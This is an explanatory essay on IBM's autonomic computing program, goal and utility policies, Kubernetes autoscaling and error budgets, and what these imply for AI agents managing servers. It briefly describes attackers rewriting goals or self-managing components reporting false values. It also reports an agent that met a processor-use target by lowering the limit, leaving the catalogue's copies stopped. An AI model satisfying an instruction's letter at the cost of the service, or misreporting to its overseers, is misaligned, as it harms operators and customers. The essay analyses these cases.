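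Applying one policy to many servers concentrates the damage from mistakes without increasing its average amount. Suppose an administrator configures 200 servers by hand, with a 2 percent chance of a mistake on each. On average, four servers will be misconfigured. If the administrator instead writes one policy for all 200, with the same 2 percent chance of a mistake, the average is still four, but either all of the servers are misconfigured or none are. The concentration is harmful because a company can usually work around four faulty servers but not 200.

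The average damage does increase when the fault is harder to trace. If a mistake on one server takes a day to find and a mistake in a policy takes five, the expected damage from the policy rises from 4 server-days to 20. To break even, the administrator would have to get the policy right 99.6 percent of the time instead of 98. This may be possible, because someone who writes one policy can spend far longer checking it than someone who configures 200 machines can spend on each one.

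Kephart and Chess offered no measurements to support these claims. Ordinary configuration errors can also spread widely and be hard to diagnose. Brown and Patterson mention a 24-hour outage of Microsoft's DNS servers that engineers eventually traced to an operator's configuration mistake. Using goals to manage systems probably makes this problem worse, but nobody in this literature measured by how much.

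Many managers of the 2000s could probably do little harm, whatever their goals, because they were permitted few actions. IBM's Apache manager, for example, could change only two settings. It could not delete a file or send customers' data to a stranger, and if an administrator gave it the wrong target, correcting it would restore service within a few cycles.

But the possible harm depends less on the number of actions a manager can take than on the worst state it can reach and whether anyone can reverse it. With the target at 5 percent, those two settings would have been enough to keep visitors off the website. Unity's arbiter could only move servers, and it took every one of them from the trading application. Limits on actions also become weaker when managers work in layers, because an upper manager that can only set targets for others can still affect everything they control.

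The reply also fits the products that came out of the program better than the systems it hoped to build. Kephart and Chess wanted elements that would install their own upgrades, decide which functions to outsource, and negotiate contracts with suppliers. Narrow permissions would have prevented the elements from doing most of this.

### Attackers who rewrite the goals

A single goal can affect much of a self-managing system, which is as useful to an attacker as to an administrator. Kephart and Chess warned that someone who altered or manipulated high-level policies could gain much greater leverage than in an ordinary system. They thought preventing this might require a new branch of computer security, concerned with fraud and the "fraudulent persuasion" of autonomic elements.

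In Unity, for example, an attacker with access to the policy repository could have made the trading application's utility curve slightly steeper and waited for the next peak in demand. The website would have gone down, and investigators would have found no damaged software, because every server would have worked properly and the arbiter would have correctly calculated the best allocation for the altered curve.

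Persuading a system does not require access to its policies. The arbiter could not verify the values that application managers reported, so a manager could have exaggerated how much extra servers were worth to it. Kephart and Chess wanted elements to verify one another's identities and check that messages had not been altered in transit. Those measures stop impostors and tampering, but they don't prevent a manager with a valid identity from reporting false values.

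### Checks, limits and warnings

To guard against faulty goals, Kephart and Chess proposed extra validation, built-in notions of acceptable behavior, and reports that give an operator alternatives.

Validation involves several tests, each requiring different knowledge. Comparing two policies is often enough to reveal an inconsistency, and a performance model can show that a target cannot be met. Judging plausibility requires a record of what administrators normally ask for. To recognize danger, the system needs a description of harm, which is itself an objective that people have to write correctly.

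None of these tests would reliably catch an omission. "Maximize queries per second" is consistent, plausible and achievable, and it looks safe. A better test would run the proposed policy on last week's recorded demand and show the result to an administrator, who might notice the missing orders. Kephart came close to proposing this in 2005 when he asked for interfaces that show people the likely effects of their goals.

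Built-in limits can help with omissions because designers don't have to anticipate the particular mistake. A rule that every application keeps at least one server works whether the administrator forgot to specify the value of staying online, entered it incorrectly or fell victim to an attacker. But a limit also applies when it shouldn't. For example, the rule would keep a server running for an application that is sending corrupt data to customers because of a fault, when it may be better to give that application no servers.

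Reporting is most useful when a goal is unachievable and the system can detect this. A manager that has 10 servers and needs 11 could report the shortage and let a person choose whether to relax the target for gold customers, relax the one for silver, or buy another server. Reporting doesn't help when the goal is faulty but the system can fully meet it.

Engineers built parts of all three. For validation, Lupu and Sloman had a tool by 1997, before the program began, that detected contradictory policies. Calinescu's minimum processor share and the IBM team's ban on giving trading zero servers were built-in limits, but their designers wrote each for a single application, and they fell far short of a general sense of acceptable behavior. WebSphere could report a problem by creating a task for a person, but only after persistent violations of a service policy, when the goal had already failed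 in operation. Unity, by contrast, accepted a new utility function during a run, and Walsh and colleagues describe no step that examined the function first.

### Requirements that expect partial failure

Specialists in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that defines what a system should do, took up the problem around 2010. They had long written requirements with the word "shall", as in "the system shall respond within one second". A system either meets such a requirement or doesn't, and it has no guidance when it can't.

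Whittle and colleagues designed RELAX, a requirements language, to fill this gap. In their example, an office computer synchronizes the business contacts on Alice's two phones and desktop. The original requirement is that all devices use the same data at all times. If one phone breaks, a system that strictly enforces this requirement may return the other devices to the old data to keep them consistent, and Alice may miss something important.

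The relaxed version requires only that AS MANY devices AS POSSIBLE share the same data at any moment, and that EVENTUALLY all of them do. The capitalized words are operators of the language.

The system may now update the two working devices and find another way to reach the third, perhaps through a nearby device. The analyst doesn't have to list the possible faults or the responses to them.

RELAX defines its flexible phrases in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "Roughly two", for example, can be fully true of 2.0, half true of 2.25, and false of anything above 2.5. If "synchronization is on time" is true to a degree of 0.5, synchronization is somewhat late, whereas a 50 percent probability means that it will turn out either on time or late.

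Analysts first decide which requirements must always hold, and leave those unrelaxed. For each of the others, they write down the relevant facts about the environment, what the sensors can measure, how the measurements relate to the facts, and which other requirements depend on it. Writing down how measurements relate to facts helps guard against poor proxies, because a colleague can dispute a written assumption such as "liquid leaving the cup shows how much Mary drinks".

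This flexibility means that a system never strictly violates a requirement to act "as early as possible", however late it acts, because the requirement's degree of truth falls with time but never reaches zero. An analyst who needs a deadline still has to state one. Whittle and colleagues tried RELAX on the plan for Mary's home, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE had written independently. They had to stand in for the people who would decide which requirements could be relaxed, so the case study mainly tests whether the language can express realistic requirements.

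*Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-driven Adaptation*, by Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, describes FLAGS, a goal model that also uses degrees of satisfaction. It separates crisp goals, which are either met or not, from fuzzy goals, which can be partly met. Their example is a laundry that should keep fewer than five dirty items waiting while using little energy. If the designer lets satisfaction fall from 1 at five items to 0 at fifteen, ten items score 0.5, and the system can distinguish a small backlog from a large one. The backlog goal has a priority of 4 and the energy goal a priority of 2, so the system relaxes the energy goal first.

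A fuzzy goal is in effect a utility function for one quantity. It avoids the abrupt steps that caused trouble in IBM's projects, but someone still has to choose the shape of its curve.

FLAGS also includes adaptive goals, which specify a response when another goal fails. For example, if a washing machine switches off mid-cycle, the response is to turn it on again, add powder and reset the program, with the clothes already in the drum. Pasquale and Spoletini later used FLAGS to assess how serious a violation is in systems that combine several services, so that the severity can guide the response.

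Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, avoided fuzzy logic. An awareness requirement is a requirement about whether another requirement succeeds. One of their examples, for an ambulance dispatch system, is

SuccessRate(G-SearchCallDB, 95%, 7d)

The goal G-SearchCallDB is to search the database of emergency calls. Its awareness requirement is that at least 95 percent of searches succeed over a week, so with 400 searches, at least 380 must succeed. Awareness requirements can also refer to one another. A second one sets a monthly target for the first, which must be met 75 percent of the time, so two bad weeks out of four are too many. After one bad week, the system might just mark calls as possibly ambiguous, while two would justify a closer look at the database.

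The same notation can also be used to monitor assumptions. The dispatch system assumes that telephone and internet connections work, and an awareness requirement can specify that this must be true 99 percent of the time. Such monitoring partly addresses the problem of outdated objectives, because it can alert people when the conditions behind a goal have changed, but it cannot detect that people have changed their minds.

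Souza and colleagues tested the monitoring software on scenarios in which they knew whether each requirement should succeed or fail, and it gave the right answer every time. On an ordinary server of the period, it processed 137 pairs of events per second, and recording the events typically slowed the monitored system by less than 1 percent. These tests show that the monitor can check written requirements at a reasonable speed, but they do not address whether 95 percent is the right figure.

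One of their examples also shows how a system's response to missing an objective can weaken that objective. The dispatch system should get 60 percent of ambulances to the scene within 10 minutes and 80 percent within 15, and it alerts all users if it misses these targets. It then lowers the targets to 50 and 70 percent, so that it sends another alert only if performance gets worse. This is a sensible way to avoid repeated messages, but ambulances could then remain slower than the original targets require with no further warning, so someone has to remember to restore those targets.

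None of the three methods can monitor or relax a requirement that nobody wrote. Chopra (2011) raised a different objection in *Requirements-Driven Adaptation*, arguing that requirements engineering takes a centralized view of a system and therefore cannot model adaptation among several independent agents. A success rate for the whole system is little help in deciding what to do when its parts belong to people with different requirements.

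### Undoing a mistake

Brown and Patterson's approach does not depend on stating the right goal in advance. They built an e-mail server that operators could return to an earlier state, correct, and bring up to date again, steps they called rewind, repair and replay.

Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and it deletes legitimate mail for two hours. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but lose everything that happened since the backup was made. In Brown and Patterson's system, a program in front of the mail server records each incoming message and user request before the server processes it. A storage system underneath regularly saves the state of the whole server, including its operating system. The operator rewinds to a point before the mistake, fixes the filter, and replays the recorded messages and requests through the repaired server, which now delivers the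 mail it had deleted.

The method assumes very little about whether the server was working correctly. It saves users' requests separately from what the server did with them, and it allows any repair. Validating goals in software requires a description of what makes a goal bad, but this method only needs a person to recognize a bad result. If a faulty policy caused the damage, the operator has to correct it before the replay, or the system will repeat the mistake. But correcting a policy after seeing its effects is much easier than foreseeing all of them.

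Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic for 10,000 users at peak load. It added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold roughly three and a half weeks of records. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, though they estimated that better access to the storage system would cut this to seconds. Replay was only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of mail took about 23 minutes. At that rate, an operator who discovered a mistake after ten hours of peak traffic would need nearly eight hours to replay that traffic. They left for a later study whether undo helps human operators.

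Undo becomes difficult once people outside the system have seen the results. If a corrected filter removes a message that someone has already read, the system can only leave a note in the mailbox explaining the removal. If the server wrongly rejects a message, the system notifies the sender that it will keep trying, typically for four hours, and an operator who fixes the fault within that time can still deliver the message. After the final rejection, the system does not deliver the message even if the repaired server would accept it, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

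Undo is therefore much better at recovering data than at making up for poor service. An operator could have reversed the decision to take every server from Unity's trading application, but customers who wanted to trade during the outage would still have missed their chance.

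## Why the program fell short of its vision, and what survived of it

In its 2001 manifesto for autonomic computing, IBM wanted business owners to instruct their systems in ordinary language, a much more ambitious goal than web servers with adjustable targets. One sample instruction told the system to watch the company's competitors and, if they were ahead in some market, to adjust prices and the supply chain. No system from the program came close to following such an instruction. But software that works toward targets set by people is now routine in data centers, and most of it uses goals or thresholds instead of the utility functions that IBM's researchers preferred.

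### Ten years of papers

Kephart reviewed the program's first decade in a June 2011 keynote, and IBM published the slides. Kephart counted over 8,000 papers on autonomic computing, more than 200 patents, and nearly 200 conferences and workshops that invited papers on the subject.

To find out what researchers were working on, Kephart searched Google Scholar for "autonomic computing" and for the name of the field's main conference, and kept the thousand most cited results. Kephart then sorted these papers into categories from the 2003 vision article, such as the four aims, policy, and human interaction, and plotted each category's share by year.

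Self-optimization attracted steady work, and Kephart called for more on the other three aims. Work on benchmarks for those aims had mostly stagnated after a promising start. Papers on human interaction had never been common, and Kephart wrote that they "became extinct in 2006", adding "BAD!" Studies of whole systems were increasing, which Kephart welcomed, but few prototypes yet addressed several aims at once.

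This method measures attention rather than success, and does so unevenly. The thousand most cited papers were about an eighth of the literature, and papers from 2009 and 2010 had little time to collect citations. A few papers also dominated the citation count. The 998 papers in the final data had 29,999 citations in total. The vision article had 2,595, while the median paper had 11.

The disappearance of papers on human interaction is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The data contain about 100 papers a year, so if the topic had kept even a 1 percent share, the probability of finding no such paper in four years would be 0.99^400, or about 2 percent. But the search covered only work that used the program's name or appeared at its conference. Kandogan, Haber and colleagues were still publishing on system administrators in 2009, so research on the people who run computers continued, though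 it was no longer a visible part of autonomic computing.

### The forecast of 200 million workers

The manifesto's estimate of more than 200 million IT workers for a billion people online amounts to one worker for every five users. The internet passed a billion users around 2005, and no workforce of that size appeared. With more than five billion people online today, the same ratio would require over a billion IT workers.

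Dobson and colleagues reviewed the program's progress in 2010. They repeated the forecast as up to 200 million workers, but compared that number with the US labor force, while IBM had compared it with the whole population. According to *Adopting Autonomic Computing Capabilities in Existing Large-Scale Systems* (Li, Chen and Hassan, 2018), Dobson and colleagues concluded that the original vision was still unfulfilled and that the field needed a proper engineering discipline.

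The forecast did not come true, but IBM had offered it as a warning about what would happen without new kinds of automation. Likewise, the manifesto's telephone example isn't wrong just because AT&T never hired the extra operators. Some form of automation did keep the number of IT workers down, but it is much less clear how much autonomic computing contributed.

### Competing explanations

In his keynote, Kephart pointed to cloud computing as one other candidate for the credit. Google, Amazon and Facebook could "get away with" highly standardized machines, and companies that rented computing from a provider managed less of their own. Suppose a patch takes a day to test on each kind of server. A company with 200 servers of 20 kinds needs 20 days of testing, or one day for every ten servers. A provider with 100,000 servers of five kinds needs five days, or one day for every 20,000 servers.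 The provider has mostly avoided having a mixture of machines rather than solved the problem of managing one.

Kephart listed cloud computing among the trends the field had not anticipated. Yet the manifesto had described an "e-sourcing" provider that would serve thousands of customers from shared machines, with over 95 percent of its administration automated. IBM had foreseen this kind of business but expected autonomic computing to come first and make it possible.

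Uniform machines are a good explanation for why many companies lost interest in what IBM was selling. They don't explain why research on human interaction disappeared, because Amazon only began renting out virtual machines in 2006, the year Kephart gives for that disappearance. Cloud providers also still needed automation, and Kephart expected their outages to be more embarrassing and costly than those of ordinary companies, as AWS's was in 2025.

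Companies that kept their own systems faced a different obstacle. Li and colleagues added self-tuning to a commercial system with millions of lines of code that thousands of organizations depended on. The system typically read its settings from files at startup, so nobody could adjust them while it ran, and even experienced developers did not clearly understand how the settings affected performance. Developers were busy with features customers had requested, and a redesign risked introducing new faults. The team succeeded by working as a research project separate from normal development and changing only a few hundred lines of the original code. This is only one system, but older business software often has the same problems.

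Products from different vendors also had no common language for goals. Even two of IBM's own products, WebSphere and Tivoli, needed a converter between their objectives. *Agents and Service-Oriented Computing for Autonomic Computing* (Brazier, Kephart and colleagues, 2009) set out a research agenda for combining autonomic computing with software agents and standard web services. In 2011, Kephart still expected the interfaces to converge.

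Researchers had trouble reusing each other's work too. *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (2025) cites a retrospective on Rainbow, a well-known research framework for self-adaptive systems. Teams that used Rainbow had to build everything themselves, including the sensors, the control logic and the application. Later frameworks could build on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, because all the major cloud providers support its interface. This is good evidence that the lack of a shared interface held the field back, but weaker evidence that the field needed a shared language of value, because the Kubernetes interface describes programs and machines without assigning value to anything.

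Benchmarks may explain why self-optimization did better than the other aims. David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had warned the field that benchmarks drive innovation and that practically all of them measured performance. He expected little progress on self-configuration, self-healing and self-protection without benchmarks for them, and Kephart concluded that Patterson had been right.

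Such benchmarks are hard to design. McCann and Huebscher pointed out in *Evaluation issues in Autonomic Computing* that researchers had not even agreed on what an autonomic system was. The two counted a database as autonomic if it changed its plan for a query while the query was running, but not if it only picked the best plan in advance.

Even with a definition, comparing two systems requires judging what matters. Suppose one system repairs nine of ten kinds of fault in ten minutes each, and another repairs seven kinds in one minute each. Which is better depends on how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does if unrepaired. A benchmark's designer therefore needs something close to a utility function, and has the same difficulty specifying it as the administrators did. Performance is easier to compare, because counting requests per second is often enough.

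The pattern in Kephart's data fits Patterson's warning, but the causation could run the other way, since people rarely design benchmarks for problems that few study. Self-optimization also had the advantage of existing mathematics from queueing theory and control theory.

The last explanation is that researchers gained little by studying what administrators wanted. Kephart's citation counts give it only weak support. The 2003 paper on elicitation by Boutilier, Das and colleagues had 52 citations, when only 129 papers in the data had 50 or more. A paper from the same year on the user experience of autonomic computing had 29, close to the average of 30 and well above the median. So papers on these subjects could find readers. However, the elicitation paper's method queried software rather than people, and studying people was slow. In the time that Barrett and colleagues spent watching administrators,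 a researcher could have run many simulations. The time needed for each result seems a likelier deterrent than a lack of readers, but nobody in this literature tested either explanation.

### Target states in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is the clearest example of the program's ideas in daily use, whether or not its designers took them from IBM. It runs applications in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, reported in its annual survey that 82 percent of container users run Kubernetes in production. The figure leaves out companies that don't use containers, and CNCF benefits from a high number, but the system is clearly widespread.

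The *Controllers* page of the official Kubernetes documentation explains the system using a thermostat, the same example as in IBM's manifesto. A person specifies a desired state, such as three running copies of a web application. Programs called controllers keep comparing the actual state with the desired one and act on any difference. If a machine fails and only two copies are left, a controller has another one started. *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) describes automatic scaling in Kubernetes in terms of IBM's four-step cycle.

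The desired state is a goal policy. Its author doesn't need separate rules for failed machines, crashed programs and accidental deletions, because the same sentence covers all three. The manager also needs hardly any planning, since it can replace a missing copy by starting another. But the goal is about machinery, and Walsh and colleagues disliked rules for the same reason. The controller can meet its goal with three healthy copies that are all too slow for the customers.

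Kubernetes also limits conflicts between managers. It uses many simple controllers, each responsible for one aspect of the system, and labels show which objects belong to which controller. The controller for short-lived jobs therefore doesn't delete copies of a permanent web application. This keeps controllers from undoing each other's work, but it doesn't rule out indirect interactions like those between IBM's performance and power managers. According to the documentation, a Kubernetes system may never reach a stable state, which is acceptable as long as the controllers can still make useful changes.

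### Scaling by a threshold

Someone still has to decide that three copies are enough. Kubernetes can adjust the number itself with its Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026), in *ScaleBench*, describe as still the most widely adopted autoscaling mechanism for the system. For each application, a person chooses a measurement, often processor use, and a target for it. The autoscaler then calculates

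desired copies = current copies × current measurement / target

and rounds up. Suppose four copies are 75 percent busy and the target is 50 percent. The formula gives 4 × 75 / 50, or six copies. If the same work spreads evenly over six copies, each will be 50 percent busy. With a target of 80 percent, the formula gives 3.75, so the autoscaler keeps four.

To the user this is a goal policy, but it is implemented by a fixed rule that the user never has to write. The rule needs no model of response times because it assumes only that work divides evenly. The target is a proxy for good service, like the one in IBM's Apache manager.

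Whoever sets an autoscaler's target also decides how much computing capacity to use to reduce slow responses, although neither the capacity nor the slow responses appear in the policy. *ScalerEval* (2025) tested the Kubernetes autoscaler on a demonstration web shop with targets of 20, 50 and 80 percent. Without automatic scaling, the shop violated its service-level objective 96 percent of the time. With a target of 20 percent, the rate fell to 3 percent, but the shop used about 3.4 times as much processor capacity and 3.8 times as much memory.

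Researchers have built many autoscalers that address such trade-offs directly, but few companies use them, partly because they take work to install. Wang and colleagues compared the built-in autoscaler with two from research. They could use the built-in one as it was, but they had to rewrite one of the research autoscalers, a decentralized design, in another form. The other, PBScaler, searches for the allocation that uses the fewest resources while keeping response times within the objective. It needs a model that predicts violations, and the team had to retrain that model for their own machines.

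Straesser, Grohmann and colleagues also studied why research autoscalers rarely reach production, in *Why Is It Not Solved Yet?*. Wang and colleagues list the choice of measurements and the complexity of configuration among the obstacles they found. Learning from experience, as Unity's learner did, has not removed these obstacles. In *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*, Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025) call the use of reinforcement learning in production "negligible". They blame changes in workloads and systems that make earlier learning unreliable, measurements that arrive late or wrong, and interference from the rest of the platform, which makes it hard to tell what an action caused. Unity's learner, which ran on five servers with artificial traffic, faced little of this.

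### Objectives that allow some failure

Service-level objectives come closest to IBM's hope that people would state what they wanted in terms of service. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) illustrates them with a system for approving documents. The promise to users is a clear decision on each document within an expected time. An indicator measures the outcome, such as the share of documents that get a decision, and the objective sets a target for that indicator. Engineers still look at processor use to explain problems, but normal processor use doesn't prove that documents are getting decisions.

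An objective is normally below 100 percent, and *Site Reliability Engineering (SRE) and Observations on SRE Process* (2025) defines the difference as the error budget. If a service must respond fast enough in 99.9 percent of the minutes in a 30-day month, the budget is 0.1 percent of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes. A team that has used only five of those minutes can release a risky new feature, but one that has used 40 should probably wait.

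This is a goal policy with a stated tolerance. Like any goal, it treats 99.91 percent and 99.99 percent as equally good, but the budget gives people guidance before the goal fails, which the goals in IBM's papers did not.

*BACC* (2026) uses the budget to control an autoscaler. The software measures violations every minute. At regular intervals, it derives an acceptable level of risk from the remaining budget and runs enough copies to meet forecast demand at that risk. Ten days into the month, an even pace would have used about 14 of the 43 minutes. If the service has used only five, the autoscaler can run fewer copies to save money. If it has used 30, the autoscaler adds copies early. The trade-off between cost and slow responses therefore changes with the remaining budget, although nobody has put a price on a slow response.

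### Why goals spread further than utility functions

| What a person writes | Kind of policy | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run three copies | Goal | Whether three copies give good service |
| Keep processors 50 percent busy | Goal, with a built-in rule to reach it | How much money fast responses are worth |
| Respond fast enough in 99.9 percent of minutes | Goal with a tolerance | How bad it is to miss the goal, and whether doing better has any value |

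These policies succeeded partly because a team can set an objective without assigning values to outcomes it has never seen, and both the team and its customers can check whether the service met it. Goals and thresholds also need simpler models. If the autoscaler's formula is slightly wrong, the next measurement shows the error and the autoscaler corrects it. An error in a model of value can go unnoticed until the system abandons an application at peak demand.

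Renting computers by the hour also weakened the case for utility functions. The gold and silver customers competed in the busy hour only because the company had ten servers and needed eleven. A company with its own data center could not get another server within the hour, but a cloud customer can rent one within minutes, so the two services no longer compete. The provider's price in effect replaces the arbiter, and the company only has to decide whether to accept the bill. This argument fails when capacity runs out, as it can during a large outage, because someone must again decide which customers to serve first.

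Numerical objectives survived. PBScaler's search minimizes a quantity, as did many of the systems in IBM's papers. But PBScaler's designers wrote the objective, and the person who runs the application supplies only a limit on response time. Similarly, WebSphere's customers entered a target and left the formula to IBM.

Kephart, one of the program's founders, also came to doubt the original approach. In the keynote *Viewing Autonomic Computing through the Lens of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kephart set out to attack the use of utility functions as "fundamentally flawed". Kephart proposed a software assistant that would help people analyze data and make decisions, and would respond to their speech, pointing and facial expressions. This design centered on conversation with people, fifteen years after research on human interaction had faded from the program.

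## What the findings imply for AI agents

Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, have made it easy to instruct a computer in ordinary language, as IBM's manifesto imagined. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands on a server. Some agents now manage servers, so they are autonomic managers in IBM's sense, and the findings of autonomic computing apply to them almost unchanged. For agents that write software or do research, the findings are only an analogy, and some carry over much better than others.

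### Language models as managers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft and Nanjing University, asked whether language models could make the self-managing systems in Kephart and Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* a reality. They put agents in charge of Sock Shop, a demonstration web store made up of small services running on Kubernetes. Each service had its own agent, and a group manager above them split larger requests into tasks.

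Two components now carry out IBM's four steps. The planner, a language model, writes commands, and the executor, an ordinary program, runs them and returns the output. The planner judges from the output whether it has reached the goal and, if not, writes more commands. Monitoring no longer needs its own software, because the planner can write a command that requests a measurement. The feedback loop is still there, but nobody has fitted a model of the server or derived a control rule.

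The team tested requests of increasing difficulty. Some named a single step, such as restarting a service, and others required planning, such as reducing response times. In the hardest tests, the team damaged the store by replacing working software with a dummy, using up all of a service's processor time, or continually raising the traffic. They asked the agents to check whether the store met its objectives and to repair it if it didn't. The objectives were goal policies: every service healthy, processor and memory use below 50 percent, and 99 percent of requests answered within 200 milliseconds.

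| Task | Success, one agent with one service | Success, group manager with agents below it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a single step | 100% | Not tested |
| Carry out a request that takes planning | 87% | 58% |
| Judge whether the store meets its objectives | 74% | 90% |
| Find the cause of a fault | 50% | 50% |
| Repair the fault | 25% | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues took the higher repair rate as a sign that a hierarchy helps. But the 25 percent rate comes from only 12 attempts and the 42 percent rate from 19, so the difference could easily be chance. The agents also ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which later models far outperform. The kinds of failure they showed are more useful today than their failure rates.

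The group manager failed in all three runs with rising traffic, although it succeeded in all six runs with the other two faults. This is odd, because Unity's arbiter handled rising traffic in 2004 and the Kubernetes autoscaler handles it with one line of arithmetic. These agents were weak at arithmetic, and half of their eight wrong judgments about the store's condition came from comparing two numbers incorrectly. It would be better to have the language model set up the autoscaler and let the autoscaler do the arithmetic. When the team asked the agent to do this, it succeeded every time.

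Another failure shows a missing objective. The team told an agent to bring the catalogue service's processor use below 30 percent of its limit, and the agent lowered the limit. If a service uses 40 units out of 100, cutting its limit to 50 raises the figure from 40 percent to 80 and leaves the service short of processor time. In one run, the catalogue's copies stopped working. A stopped copy uses no processor time, so the result arguably satisfied the instruction. Two of the researchers graded the runs by hand and counted this one as a failure because a web store obviously needs a working catalogue. The instruction didn't include that requirement, and the agent had evidently not inferred it.

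Several members of the team published a follow-up paper in 2025 on self-learning agents for the same kind of system. *TinyAC* (2025) cites both papers and applies the program's principles to devices with limited resources.

### Counting nines

Newer tests cover more of an administrator's job. According to *The Last Human Gate* (2026), IBM's ITBench (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes scenarios from site reliability, compliance and security, and financial operations. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. They considered it unclear how well agents handle the complexity of real infrastructure, and they plan to expand the benchmark to 40 to 60 tasks, including redesigning systems after an incident.

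Tests of this size can rank agents, but they can't establish that an agent is reliable enough to run a service alone. Each combination in InfraBench made 36 attempts. Even a perfect score would not rule out a true failure rate of 8 percent, because an agent with that rate would get through 36 attempts without a failure about one time in 20. Engineers count reliability in nines, with 99.9 percent as three nines, and the subtitle of *Incident-Arena* (2026) includes the goal of getting agents to "the last nine of reliability". Showing with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 successes in a row. The tasks would have to be varied, because three attempts at one task provide less evidence than one attempt at each of three tasks.

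Modest failure rates also become a bigger problem when a task is repeated. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at a nightly job has less than an even chance of getting through a week without failing. Human operators also fail, and they cause a large share of outages, so it is fairer to compare agents with them than with perfection.

### What kind of policy is a sentence?

An instruction in ordinary language can express a rule, a goal or a utility function, so it is not a fourth kind of policy. "Restart the catalogue" specifies an action. "Answer 99 percent of requests within 300 milliseconds" is a goal. "Keep the store fast, but don't spend much on it" is roughly a utility function without the numbers. Older managers would have rejected an incomplete policy, but an AI agent fills in whatever the instruction leaves open.

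One of the Sock Shop tasks was to set up automatic scaling with "sensible thresholds", and the agent passed in all three runs. But the threshold sets the trade-off between cost and speed. In the *ScalerEval* experiments, a low threshold nearly eliminated slow responses and more than tripled the use of processor capacity. A person who asks for "sensible thresholds" leaves that trade-off to the agent, possibly without knowing it exists.

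The group manager made a similar choice when the team asked it to bring the combined response time of two services under 400 milliseconds. It measured about 400 for the store's front end and 700 for the catalogue, and told each agent to get below 200. This meant halving the front end's time and cutting the catalogue's by more than 70 percent. Targets of 100 and 300, or 300 and 100, would also have met the request and might have been much easier to achieve. The even split was a reasonable guess, and the runs succeeded, but it set a trade-off that no person had stated and that would be hard to find afterwards without reading the manager's messages.

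The main advantage of stating goals in sentences is that an agent can infer exceptions. Kephart's rule about installing patches every four months failed because its author could not list every reason to wait. An agent given the same instruction can recognize that December is a shop's busiest month, read a colleague's warning about the payroll program, and postpone the update, even though the instruction lists no exceptions.

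However, an administrator can't see how much weight the agent gives each reason. In the earlier example, updating now costs $18,000 more in downtime than updating next month. If the agent prefers to wait when the risk of a break-in is 1 percent, it is acting as if a break-in would cost less than $1.8 million. Nobody entered a cost for a break-in, but an administrator can estimate the one implied by the agent's choices by giving it the same decision with different risks. If the agent switches to updating at once when the risk reaches 3 percent, the implied cost is $18,000 divided by 0.03, or $600,000.

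This amounts to elicitation with the agent answering the questions instead of the administrator. It takes little effort and would catch gross errors before a policy goes live. It could also reveal that the agent has no single utility function to correct, which is a worse problem than a wrong number. This would be the case if, for example, rewording the question moved the switch from 3 percent to 1 percent, which triples the implied cost.

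### OpenAI's Model Spec

A user's instruction is only part of what governs an agent. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. It serves roughly the same purpose as Unity's policy repository, except that it has to cover everything people might ask for.

Many of the Model Spec's devices would have been familiar to IBM's researchers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that no user or developer can override, and defaults that apply until somebody asks for something else. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, which amounts to a strict priority among people. For gray areas, the Spec lists considerations without weighting them. For example, to control its side effects, an agent should keep its actions in proportion to the task and favor steps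 that it can reverse. This list is a decent first draft of the "deep-seated notions" that Kephart and Chess never described.

In October 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the Model Spec on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care in their work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models take more consequential actions as they improve and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This is the same patching problem, and OpenAI is responding by teaching models the purpose of the rules.

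The new text also warns against going too far in that direction, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model that follows instructions only literally is useless in cases their author did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should point out what the person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. Kephart and Chess proposed much the same for a system with an unachievable goal. This approach works well when a person is there to answer, but an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply.

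Mowshowitz finds the five values hard to fault individually but notes that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. An example in which every value favors the same action doesn't show how to weigh the values against each other, just as WebSphere's importance levels had no visible effect until the system was overloaded. If a spec has too few examples in which the values conflict, training determines how the agent trades them off.

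OpenAI argued in a March article that intelligence alone will not let a model work out the trade-offs from a short list of values. In its view, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics because success has an objective definition, but it does not determine how much freedom to give up for how much safety. OpenAI also reports that people inside the company often reached agreement once they had written a trade-off down precisely enough to disagree about it. This is weak evidence because it is the company's account of its own process, but it fits the case of the auditor and the sales director, whose disagreement was not apparent until each had to name a figure.

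### From stating preferences to checking guesses

The difficulty of eliciting administrators' preferences has changed more than anything else the program found. Administrators no longer need to express their preferences as numbers, and they have less need to state them in advance, because an agent can ask when a situation arises. By then the administrator knows the relevant details, such as which server is overloaded and what the payroll department said that morning. If people form some of their preferences only when they need them, asking at that point is better than any questionnaire given in advance.

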